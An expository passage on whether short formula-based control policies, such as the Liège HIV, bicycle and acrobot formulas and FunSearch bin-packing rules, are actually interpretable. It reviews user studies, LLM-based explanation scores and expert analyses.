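Maes and colleagues offered their most ambitious interpretation for √E′ / ln(T₁′), the best formula for HIV treatment with lookahead. After the next five days, E′ is the number of immune cells that attack infected cells, and T₁′ is the number of healthy cells of the type that HIV mainly infects. In their reading, the policy strengthens the immune response without letting these healthy cells become too numerous, since more of them would help the virus multiply. They believed such results could be of major interest to doctors.

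The first half of this reading is sound, because the number of immune cells (E) dominates the formula. In the model that Ernst and colleagues used, an untreated patient can settle into a sick state with E = 24 or a healthy one with E = 353,108. From the sick state to the healthy one, √E rises from about 5 to 594, while ln(T₁) rises only from 12.0 to 13.8.

The second half is doubtful, because successful treatment raises T₁ about sixfold, from about 164,000 cells per millilitre in the sick state to about 968,000 in the healthy state. The virus does infect these cells, and the formula does lower the score when T₁ rises, but it would be wrong to read the formula as advice to keep T₁ low.

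T₁ may be standing in for a penalty on treatment that the formula leaves out. In the task, five days on the first drug lowers the reward as much as losing about ten immune cells per millilitre. The formula has no term for this penalty, but both drugs protect T₁ cells, so dividing by ln(T₁′) slightly lowers the score of any treatment.

In the sick state, five days on both drugs raise E by about 10% and T₁ by about 20% compared with no treatment, according to a rough calculation from the model's equations. This raises √E by about 5% and ln(T₁) by less than 2%, so treatment gets the higher score.

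### A bicycle formula without an explanation

Some short formulas give little hint of their purpose. One formula for the bicycle task was 1/(7 − θ̇′/ω̇′), where θ̇′ is the speed at which the handlebars will be turning after the next step and ω̇′ is the speed at which the bicycle will be tipping over. Maes and colleagues offered no explanation for the formula, which achieved the best possible score.

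The score is 1/(7 − q), where q is the ratio of the two speeds. It rises as q approaches 7 from below, then jumps to a large negative number as soon as q passes 7. The policy therefore picks the action with the largest ratio below 7, if there is one. A positive ratio means the handlebars turn towards the side on which the bicycle is falling.

The task's equations give the ratio for each action. Suppose the handlebars are still and the rider can twist them towards the fall, away from it, or not at all.

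| Twist | q when tipping at 0.05 radians per second | Score | q when tipping at 0.02 radians per second | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the fall | 3.8 | 0.32 | 9.9 | −0.34 |
| None | −0.2 | 0.14 | −0.2 | 0.14 |
| Away from the fall | −4.3 | 0.09 | −10.4 | 0.06 |

In the faster fall, the policy twists the handlebars towards the fall. In the slower one, the 7 keeps the policy from twisting them, because the same twist would overcorrect, turning the handlebars almost ten times as fast as the bicycle is tipping.

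Steering towards the fall makes physical sense, because in these equations it pushes the bicycle back upright. *A Bicycle Can Be Self-Stable Without Gyroscopic or Caster Effects* (Kooijman, Meijaard and colleagues, 2011) describes how a real bicycle without a rider can recover from falls by steering itself.

The number 7 is harder to justify because it is the largest constant in the grammar, so the ideal limit might be 10 or 20. Maes and colleagues suggested dealing with such doubts by looking at what all the top policies have in common. They published only the winner of each search, but the bicycle has two winners with lookahead. The other, (ω̇′ − d)/θ̇′, where d is how far the rider leans, also steers towards the fall in both cases above. It has no limit of 7 and favours slow turns of the handlebars. The two formulas support steering towards the fall, but not turning the handlebars at any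 particular speed.

### The simulator inside the policy

With lookahead, the simulator is part of the policy, and reading the formula leaves it unread.

For the sliding object this hardly matters. The formula −|y + v′| depends on the next velocity, but v′ is v + 0.1a. Substituting this gives −|y + v + 0.1a|, which a person can work out without a simulator. The same substitution is possible for the bicycle, but the equations for θ̇′ and ω̇′ involve the wheels' spin, the turning radius and the rider's weight, so the formula would grow from six symbols to dozens.

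On the acrobot, the action the best formula chooses depends on the simulator's physics, whose effect varies with the pendulum's position. The formula was θ̇₂ × |θ̇₂′| − u, where θ̇₂ is the speed of the middle joint, θ̇₂′ is its speed one step later, and u is the motor's push, −5 or +5. The last term favours −5, but the first can outweigh it if the joint is moving fast enough. The speed required depends on how much the motor can change the joint's speed in one step. In the equations of Ernst and colleagues, ignoring gravity and friction, the motor changes it by 2.5 radians per second when the pendulum is straight and by 0.5 when it is folded. The policy therefore switches to +5 at about 2.2 radians per second when the pendulum is straight and about 10 when it is folded, though neither threshold appears in the formula.

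HIV treatment is the extreme case. Ernst and colleagues describe structured treatment interruption, in which patients go on and off their drugs so that the returning virus stimulates the immune system. A treatment policy has to decide when to stop and restart the drugs, but no term in √E′ / ln(T₁′) represents stopping.

The timing comes from one of the model's six differential equations. Apart from a small constant supply, the immune cells multiply only while there are between about 82 and 1,218 infected cells per millilitre. A sick patient starts with about 12,000. Drugs lower that number, and the simulated E′ improves. Once the infected cell count has fallen too far, the immune cells have too little to respond to, and pausing treatment gives a higher E′ than continuing it. The formula alone doesn't show when the patient should stop taking the drugs, or whether the two limits are wrong for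 a real patient.

The simulator also needs the patient's present condition as input. Ernst and colleagues noted in 2006 that laboratories couldn't tell healthy target cells from infected ones, which the model treats as separate variables. They also expected the course of the infection to differ between patients. For these reasons, a doctor could read this formula and still be unable to apply it.

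### Proofs about behaviour and stories about success

Some facts about a policy follow from its formula alone, such as that an idle arm's score doesn't change or that |v − a| ignores the object's position, and no experiment could overturn them. Why the policy scores well also depends on the task, and a plausible explanation of that isn't enough, because people can believe a wrong one for a long time. For example, according to Kooijman and colleagues, people commonly credit a bicycle's self-steering to the spin of the front wheel, or to the wheel trailing behind the steering axis like a caster. They built a bicycle with neither effect, and it still recovered when they pushed it sideways.

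Formulas are easy to test in the same way, by removing or changing a part and running the policy again. If r_k + min(1/t_k, ln 2) did no better than r_k + 1/t_k, the cap would be an accident of the search. Replacing the 7 in the bicycle formula with 5 or 20 would show whether that limit matters.

For HIV treatment, the obvious way to test whether T₁ helps is to drop it and use E′ alone. The search did try E′ alone and selected the longer formula, but this is weak evidence that T₁ helps, because on this task the search may have stopped testing a formula after a single trial. Maes and colleagues didn't publish the score of E′ alone. If it is as good as the full formula's, their account of target cells and viral replication explains a term that doesn't improve the policy.

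## Whether people can read and understand short formulas

Explaining the Liège formulas took algebra, numerical examples and each task's published equations, and these still didn't explain the 7 in the bicycle formula. But Maes and colleagues wrote that small formulas are easy to interpret, and called a policy interpretable if it takes only a few symbols to describe. They didn't test this on readers, and they published only their own interpretations.

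Other researchers rely on the same assumption. Saulières calls a policy inherently understandable when its form makes it interpretable, and puts the Liège formulas in that group. In *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models* (2023), Bashir, Bowling and Lelis observed that researchers commonly present a program and simply claim it is interpretable. They suspected that proper tests are rare because they are slow and expensive and need participants who can program.

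### What a count of symbols misses

Maes and colleagues acknowledged that a policy's length depends on the language used to write it, so length may not match what human experts find interpretable. If the grammar for the sliding object had a single symbol D for y + v, the policy (−y − v) × a would become −D × a, with four symbols instead of six. The policy would be the same, but a reader who didn't know what D meant would find it harder to understand.

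Any policy can be written as a short formula if the grammar has the right symbols. Bashir and colleagues pointed out that a neural network is also a program, written in a language for adding layers and units, so writing a policy as a program doesn't guarantee that people can read it. A grammar could include a trained network as a single operator. The lookahead grammar already does something similar, because E′ in the HIV formula counts as one symbol although computing it requires a simulator.

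Measuring a formula by its length also gives every operator the same weight. Both (−y − v) × a and the bicycle formula 1/(7 − θ̇′/ω̇′) have six symbols. To use the first, a reader adds two numbers and looks at the sign. The second has one division inside another, and a small change in the inner ratio can turn the highest score into the lowest.

### Timing policies written out in full

A model is simulatable if a person can work through its calculations by hand in a reasonable time. In a 2018 essay, Zachary Lipton separated two versions of this idea, based on how hard it is to work out a single action and how hard it is to read the whole policy. The two can differ a lot for a decision tree. A person follows only one path from the top to choose an action, so even a large tree may need only a few comparisons per decision.

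Without involving people, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, estimated the effort of working out one action from how long a computer took to choose it, and the effort of reading the whole policy from the size of its code in bytes.

Neither measure means much if one policy calls a fast library routine and another spells out every step. Kohler and colleagues therefore translated all policies into plain Python, with each operation written out. Their linear policy for the mountain car gives three actions these scores, where p is the car's position and v its velocity:

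- push left: 0.969p − 30.830v + 0.575
- don't push: −0.205p + 22.592v − 0.63
- push right: −0.763p + 8.237v + 0.054

This index-based policy scores each action with a separate formula and takes the action with the highest score. At p = −0.5, near the bottom of the valley, a car at rest gets scores of 0.09, −0.53 and 0.44, and the policy pushes right. If the car is moving left at 0.01, the scores are 0.40, −0.75 and 0.35, and the policy pushes left.

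Anyone with a calculator can do this. It takes more work to notice that, near the bottom of the valley, the policy mostly pushes in the direction of motion, much like the one-symbol formula "push = velocity". The computer's running time doesn't measure the work of noticing this.

Kohler and colleagues trained about 40,000 policies to imitate existing neural networks on control tasks, simulated robots and Atari games. They compared linear policies, small neural networks, ordinary decision trees and oblique trees, in which each branch tests a weighted sum of variables instead of a single variable. Before the policies were translated into plain Python, those of the same class almost always got similar values, even when one had many times more parameters than another.

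After the translation, the ranking of the policy classes depended on the measure. Trees needed less time per decision than neural networks, but a network could take up fewer bytes than a tree with a similar number of parameters. A neural network gave the best balance of reward and simulatability on Lunar Lander, and a tree did on Pong. None of the policies solved the game Seaquest, whose state consists of 180 numbers.

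To check their measures, Kohler and colleagues compared the results with earlier user studies, in which people found decision trees easier to understand than models built from equations. Those studies tested models that classify data. If the finding also holds for policies, a small tree may be a better choice than a short formula. But Kohler and colleagues were thinking of the equations in linear models, oblique trees and neural networks, and they tested no short formulas like those from Liège.

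Computing time is also only a rough guide to human effort, because a person takes longer to multiply by 30.830 than by 3 and a computer doesn't. Still, the method would correct one flaw in counting symbols, because the translation of a lookahead policy would have to include the simulator. The HIV policy would then grow from five symbols to a program made up mostly of differential equations.

Kohler and colleagues also measured how long a program needs to prove that a policy never takes certain actions in certain states. For example, an operator might want proof that a lunar lander never pushes itself downwards near the ground. For neural networks, the time rose steeply with network size. Maes and colleagues had argued that such properties are easier to prove for formulas, but Kohler and colleagues couldn't use proof times to compare classes of policy, because proofs about trees need different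 software.

### Passing a policy on in plain words

Bashir and colleagues used language models as stand-ins for readers. Their LINT score (short for LLM-based interpretability) measures how much of a program's behaviour survives a description in everyday language:

1. A language model receives the program and a description of its programming language. It writes a general explanation, without jargon and without going through the code line by line.
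2. Another copy of the model checks the explanation for programming terms. If it finds any, the first one writes a new explanation.
3. A third copy, which sees the explanation but not the program, tries five times to write a program that fits it.
4. A computer compares the behaviour of each new program with that of the original and keeps the best match.

They first tried this with GPT-4 on ten small programming tasks, such as finding prime numbers. Each task had a plain program and a winning entry from a contest for unreadable code. GPT-4 reconstructed all ten plain programs and none of the contest entries.

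They then tested policies for MicroRTS, the strategy game that Moraes and Lelis also used. To make the programs harder to read, they added lines that had no effect on behaviour. The table shows how often the reconstructed policy chose the same action as the original.

| Policies | Original program | Some useless lines | More useless lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 found by a search | 94.5% | 86.6% | 73.2% |
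| 10 written by people | 98% | 92% | 85% |

The 73.2% is no better than chance by one measure. Bashir and colleagues compared each policy with a random other policy from the same search, and the two agreed on 73.3% of actions. With enough useless lines, the explanation no longer helped to tell one policy from another.

A formula of six or seven symbols, however, has little room for useless lines, so they are not what makes short formulas hard to understand. A language model could describe the HIV formula as "divide the square root of the predicted number of immune cells by the logarithm of the predicted number of healthy target cells". That sentence is enough to rebuild the formula exactly, but it doesn't explain why the policy works. The bicycle formula would probably score just as well, so LINT probably wouldn't distinguish the short formulas that people understand from those they don't.

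Even for longer programs, an explanation can score well while leaving out part of the program. In one example, the original program used a nested loop to give top priority to training workers. The explanation omitted this, and so did the reconstructed program. The two programs still behaved the same, because at the start of the game the player lacks the resources or the building for anything else.

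Bashir and colleagues warned that a language model may have more information about a game than the intended readers have, or less about an unusual programming language. They also advised against using the score as a target for a search, and considered user studies the best standard. Scores from GPT-4 would be hard to compare with scores from newer models, which are better at explaining and writing code.

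### A survey on random formulas

Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020) surveyed people for *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*. Their program generated 1,000 random formulas from up to four variables, a few constants, the four arithmetic operations, powers, square roots, sines and cosines. They recruited students and staff at their own institutes, along with users of Twitter and a mathematics forum on Reddit. In about 35 days, 334 people each answered eight questions.

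Half the questions tested simulatability. For example, participants had to estimate the value of (5x₁ + 1) / cos(x₂ − 3.14) for x₁ = 8 and x₂ = 6.28. The numerator is 41 and the cosine is about −1, so the answer is −41. In other questions of this type, participants had to identify which graph belonged to a formula.

The other half of the questions tested decomposability, meaning whether a person can make sense of a model's parts. They asked how a formula behaves as one variable changes, for instance whether it is always defined. The square root of sin(x − 3.14) is not defined for every x between −1 and 1, because the sine is negative when x is positive.

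Each question had four possible answers, and participants also rated how confident they were. Virgolin and colleagues grouped formulas that shared the same four features, such as length and number of operations. They multiplied each group's share of correct answers by its average confidence, which gave a score between 0 and 100. After dropping groups with fewer than ten answers, they had 73 data points, to which they fitted this model:

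score = 79.1 − 0.2 × symbols − 0.5 × operations − 3.4 × non-arithmetic operations − 4.5 × nested non-arithmetic operations

Non-arithmetic operations are those other than addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. The last term counts how many times a non-arithmetic operation is applied directly to the result of another, as in the square root of a sine.

In this model, length itself has little effect. Adding one more variable with a plus sign lowers the score by 0.9 points. Taking a square root adds only one symbol but lowers the score by 4.1 points, or 8.6 if it applies directly to a sine. A single square root therefore lowers the score about as much as four or five extra variables. The exact size of each effect is uncertain because longer formulas also tend to contain more operations of every kind, which makes the effects hard to separate.

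The same model can score some of the formulas from earlier sections. The bicycle formula counts as seven symbols here because the survey had no separate operator for the inverse.

| Formula | Symbols | Predicted score |
|---|---|---|
| r_k + 3/(t_k + 2), bandits | 7 | 76.2 |
| 1/(7 − θ̇′/ω̇′), bicycle | 7 | 76.2 |
| √E′ / ln(T₁′), HIV treatment | 5 | 69.8 |
| UCB1 with C = 2 | 9 | 68.0 |

The shortest formula in the table gets a lower score than two longer ones, which counts against using length alone. But the model treats division like addition, so its scores don't separate the bandit formula, which has a clear explanation, from the bicycle formula, which doesn't. It also gives the lowest score to UCB1, the best understood of the four.

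All these differences are small compared with the model's average error of 26%. The model explained about half of the variation between the 73 groups. The survey also had no logarithms, absolute values, minimums or maximums, all of which are in the Liège grammar.

Virgolin and colleagues then used their survey model to search for formulas that fit data. They ran genetic programming 50 times on each of 13 datasets, with the goals of reducing the error and raising the predicted score. For comparison, they also ran it with formula length as the second goal instead of the score. The most accurate formulas from the runs with the survey model had significantly lower errors on new data than those from the runs with length for nine of the 13 datasets. They were often longer but usually contained fewer functions such as sines and logarithms.

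Virgolin and colleagues judged these formulas easier to interpret, but they didn't show them to new participants. They thought the errors were lower because a score with several components keeps a greater variety of formulas in the search.

Reading a policy also differs from answering the survey's questions. To predict a policy's choice, a person needs to know which action scores highest, and may not have to calculate any score. For (−y − v) × a, the sign of y + v is enough. The bicycle task has nine actions and a simulator, so predicting a choice there takes much more work than any survey question. A policy's variables also stand for something, such as a position or a number of cells, while the survey's were just x₁ and x₂.

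### Seeing the formula and missing the mistake

Maes and colleagues suggested that people would distrust a policy less if they could understand it. But people also need to notice when a policy is wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether seeing how a model works helps people notice its mistakes, in four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants predicted New York apartment prices with the help of a model that was a weighted sum of an apartment's features.

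Some participants had a model that predicted apartment prices from only the number of bathrooms and the floor area, while others had one that used eight features. Within each group, some saw the model's weights and others saw only the predicted price. Both models gave the same rounded predictions for every apartment in the experiment, so any difference in behavior came from how the model was presented.

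A weighted sum of two features plus a constant takes nine symbols, the same as UCB1 with C = 2. With eight features, it takes 33. The smaller model was therefore about as long as the formulas in this field, and it used only arithmetic.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants. Those with a model practised on ten apartments and then worked through twelve new ones. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model's predictions for them were much too high.

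People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at guessing its predictions. But they didn't follow those predictions more closely than people who had the eight-feature model and saw no weights, even though following them would have made their estimates more accurate. On the two unusual apartments, people who could see the weights were less likely to correct the model's mistake than people who couldn't.

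A second experiment with lower prices, closer to those in the rest of the United States, gave much the same results. In the third, participants estimated each price before seeing the model, and those who saw its weights corrected its mistakes better than in the first two experiments. In the fourth, some participants saw a note that an apartment was unusual, and for them the disadvantage of seeing the weights nearly disappeared.

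Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues concluded that the weights had probably distracted people, so they overlooked the odd combination of rooms. This is a problem for the idea that readable policies are safer, because the model people could predict best in these experiments was not the one whose mistakes they caught most often.

The third experiment suggests that, as a simple precaution, a doctor who uses a treatment formula could decide what to prescribe before looking at the formula's recommendation. Whether this would help is still a guess, because the participants were ordinary people predicting prices, whereas an engineer or doctor who works with the same formula every day may learn where it goes wrong.

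### Experts reading evolved scoring rules

In online bin packing, items of different sizes arrive one at a time, and each must go into a bin immediately. The goal is to use as few bins as possible. A program can score each bin using its free space and the size of the new item, and choose the bin with the highest score. This is an index-based policy that scores bins instead of arms.

The best-known rule is best-fit, which puts each item into the fullest bin that still has room for it. In December 2023, Romera-Paredes and colleagues published scoring rules that used fewer bins than best-fit on certain kinds of items. They found these rules with FunSearch, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites the best programs so far, much as in Bosio and Mueller's search for control policies. They wrote that FunSearch "outputs programs that tend to be interpretable".

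Herrmann and Pallez (2025) examined this claim in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem* by trying to explain the rules. They began with c12, a rule designed for bins of size 150 and items between 20 and 100. Its score depends only on the space that would be left in the bin after adding the item.

| Space left | Score |
|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 4 or 5 | 2 |
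| 6 or 7 | 1 |
| 8 to 21 | between 0.9 and 0.98 |
| more than 21 | 0.99 |

Suppose an item of size 60 arrives and the only bin in use has 75 units free. Putting it there would leave 15 units free and score 0.97. Putting it in an empty bin would leave 90 units free and score 0.99, so c12 opens a new bin, while best-fit would use the old one. Because an empty bin is always available, c12 never leaves between 8 and 21 units free, and ten lines of its code make no difference.

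The reason is easy to see once you know the item sizes. No item is smaller than 20, so a bin with 15 units free can never receive another item, and that space is wasted. The rule therefore fills a bin almost completely or leaves enough room for another item. With 500 items, it used about 2% fewer bins than best-fit. With fewer than 90, it did worse than best-fit because too few items arrived to fill the bins it had kept open.

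Herrmann and Pallez could thus say why c12 does well and where it fails. A second rule, c14, was much harder. It is for bins of size 100 and items whose sizes follow a Weibull distribution, in which very small items are rare. It starts with the expression

(b − c)²/s + b²/s² + b²/s³

where b is a bin's free space, s is the size of the item and c is the largest free space in any bin. The rule then makes this number negative unless the item fits the bin exactly. Finally, it subtracts from each bin's score the score of the bin before it in the list.

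The last step has the strange effect of making the decision depend on the order of the bins. Suppose an item of size 30 arrives, and there are three bins with 40, 70 and 100 units free, in that order. Before the last step, their scores are −121.8, −35.6 and −11.5. After it, they are −121.8, 86.2 and 24.1, so the item goes into the second bin. If the first two bins swap places in the list, the final scores become −35.6, −86.2 and 110.4, and the item goes into the third bin, which is empty.

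Herrmann and Pallez wrote that they could not interpret c14 from its code beyond this step. They then compared its choice for each item with that of worst-fit, which uses the bin with the most free space among the bins already in use. When both rules chose a bin already in use, they usually chose the same one. But c14 often opened a new bin when worst-fit would have left less than about 20 units free.

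Herrmann and Pallez ended up describing c14 as a rule that puts an item in a bin it fits exactly, if there is one. Otherwise, the rule uses the emptiest bin already in use, provided that more than 20 units would remain free, and opens a new bin if there is none. This description matches c14's decisions only roughly, but it shows that c14 uses nearly the same idea as c12. The number 20 does not appear in the code. Herrmann and Pallez noted that they would have studied a black box in the same way.

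Herrmann and Pallez gave another example from earlier research on scheduling computing jobs. The rule ranks jobs by log₁₀(r) × n + 870 × log₁₀(s), where r is the job's release time, n the number of computers it needs and s its size. They considered this nine-symbol formula readable and found that it gives some intuition, but they didn't think it was easy to interpret.

### What the FunSearch claim amounts to

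Romera-Paredes and colleagues also have a reasonable case. They also described their programs as more interpretable than raw solutions, which are answers without a program that produces them. This is a weaker claim than saying experts will understand every program. They noticed that several of their rules choose a nearly full bin only when the item fits very tightly, and Herrmann and Pallez later confirmed this for c12.

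Herrmann and Pallez asked whether someone reading a rule could have predicted that it would beat best-fit. By that demanding standard, UCB1 would probably fail too for a reader who didn't know the proof. But that reader could start to understand UCB1 from its margin of error, while nothing in c14 suggests why a bin's score should depend on its neighbour in the list.

They used what they learned from the rules to write a simpler one with two thresholds, a and b. It puts an item in the best-fitting bin if that would leave at most a units free. Otherwise it uses a bin that would have at least b units left over, and if there is none, it opens a new bin. With suitable thresholds, this rule used 0.71% fewer bins than c12 and 0.12% fewer than c14 on the items those rules were designed for. Choosing the thresholds took a few minutes on a laptop.

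Herrmann and Pallez also showed that, with bins of size c, the simple rule can need up to c/(c − b) times as many bins as the best possible packing. For c = 150 and b = 24, that is up to about 19% more bins. They acknowledged that knowing a better rule than best-fit existed had probably helped them find theirs. They also acknowledged that their study resembled the process Romera-Paredes and colleagues had envisaged, in which people examine what the search finds.

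### Where the rules stop working

Sim, Renau and Hart (2025), in *Beyond the Hype*, tested how well such rules work on items they weren't designed for. They ran five rules written by language models and five written by people on 6,064 packing problems from 12 datasets. Best-fit came first overall and used the fewest bins on all but two datasets. The rule c12 came second overall, though it was never the sole winner on any dataset. The rule c14 was the worst of the ten on every dataset and matched the best result on only one problem.

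The rule that experts could explain from its code kept working reasonably well on new problems, while the one they couldn't explain failed badly. Two rules are too few to establish a general pattern, and c12 may have done well because it often acts like best-fit. A third rule, also found by FunSearch and only a few lines long, performed best on one dataset but ranked eighth overall.

Still, the results show that a reader would need to be able to tell from a formula whether it will fail on a different kind of item before using it there. The formula c14 does fail in this way. Its code is short and open to inspection, but it took thousands of test problems to establish how badly it does.

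### Testing the policy formulas themselves

None of these studies tested people on the Liège formulas. The survey used random expressions, and the apartment experiments used a model that gives advice about prices. The bin-packing rules are the closest match because they also score actions. However, only two specialists analysed those rules, and neither recorded how long they spent on each rule or how many wrong explanations they tried first.

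The apartment experiments offer a good design for such a test, because the models behaved identically and only their presentation changed. Formulas from the same equivalence class could be compared in the same way. For the sliding object, (−y − v) × a and |y + v − a| have the same length and always lead to the same push. If people who read the first did better than people who read the second, the difference would have to come from something other than length in how the formulas are written.

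Another group could see the same policy as a decision tree, and another only a record of its decisions. The record-only group matters because Herrmann and Pallez worked out c14 from its decisions, so people might learn as much from the record as from the formula. If they did, the formula would add nothing to their understanding.

Asking participants to predict the next push would test only whether they can read the policy. To test whether they understand it, researchers could ask where the object will come to rest, or what would happen if the pushes were twice as strong. They could also include the policy |v − a|, which ignores the object's position and lets it stop away from the target, and count how many participants notice this flaw before they see the policy run.
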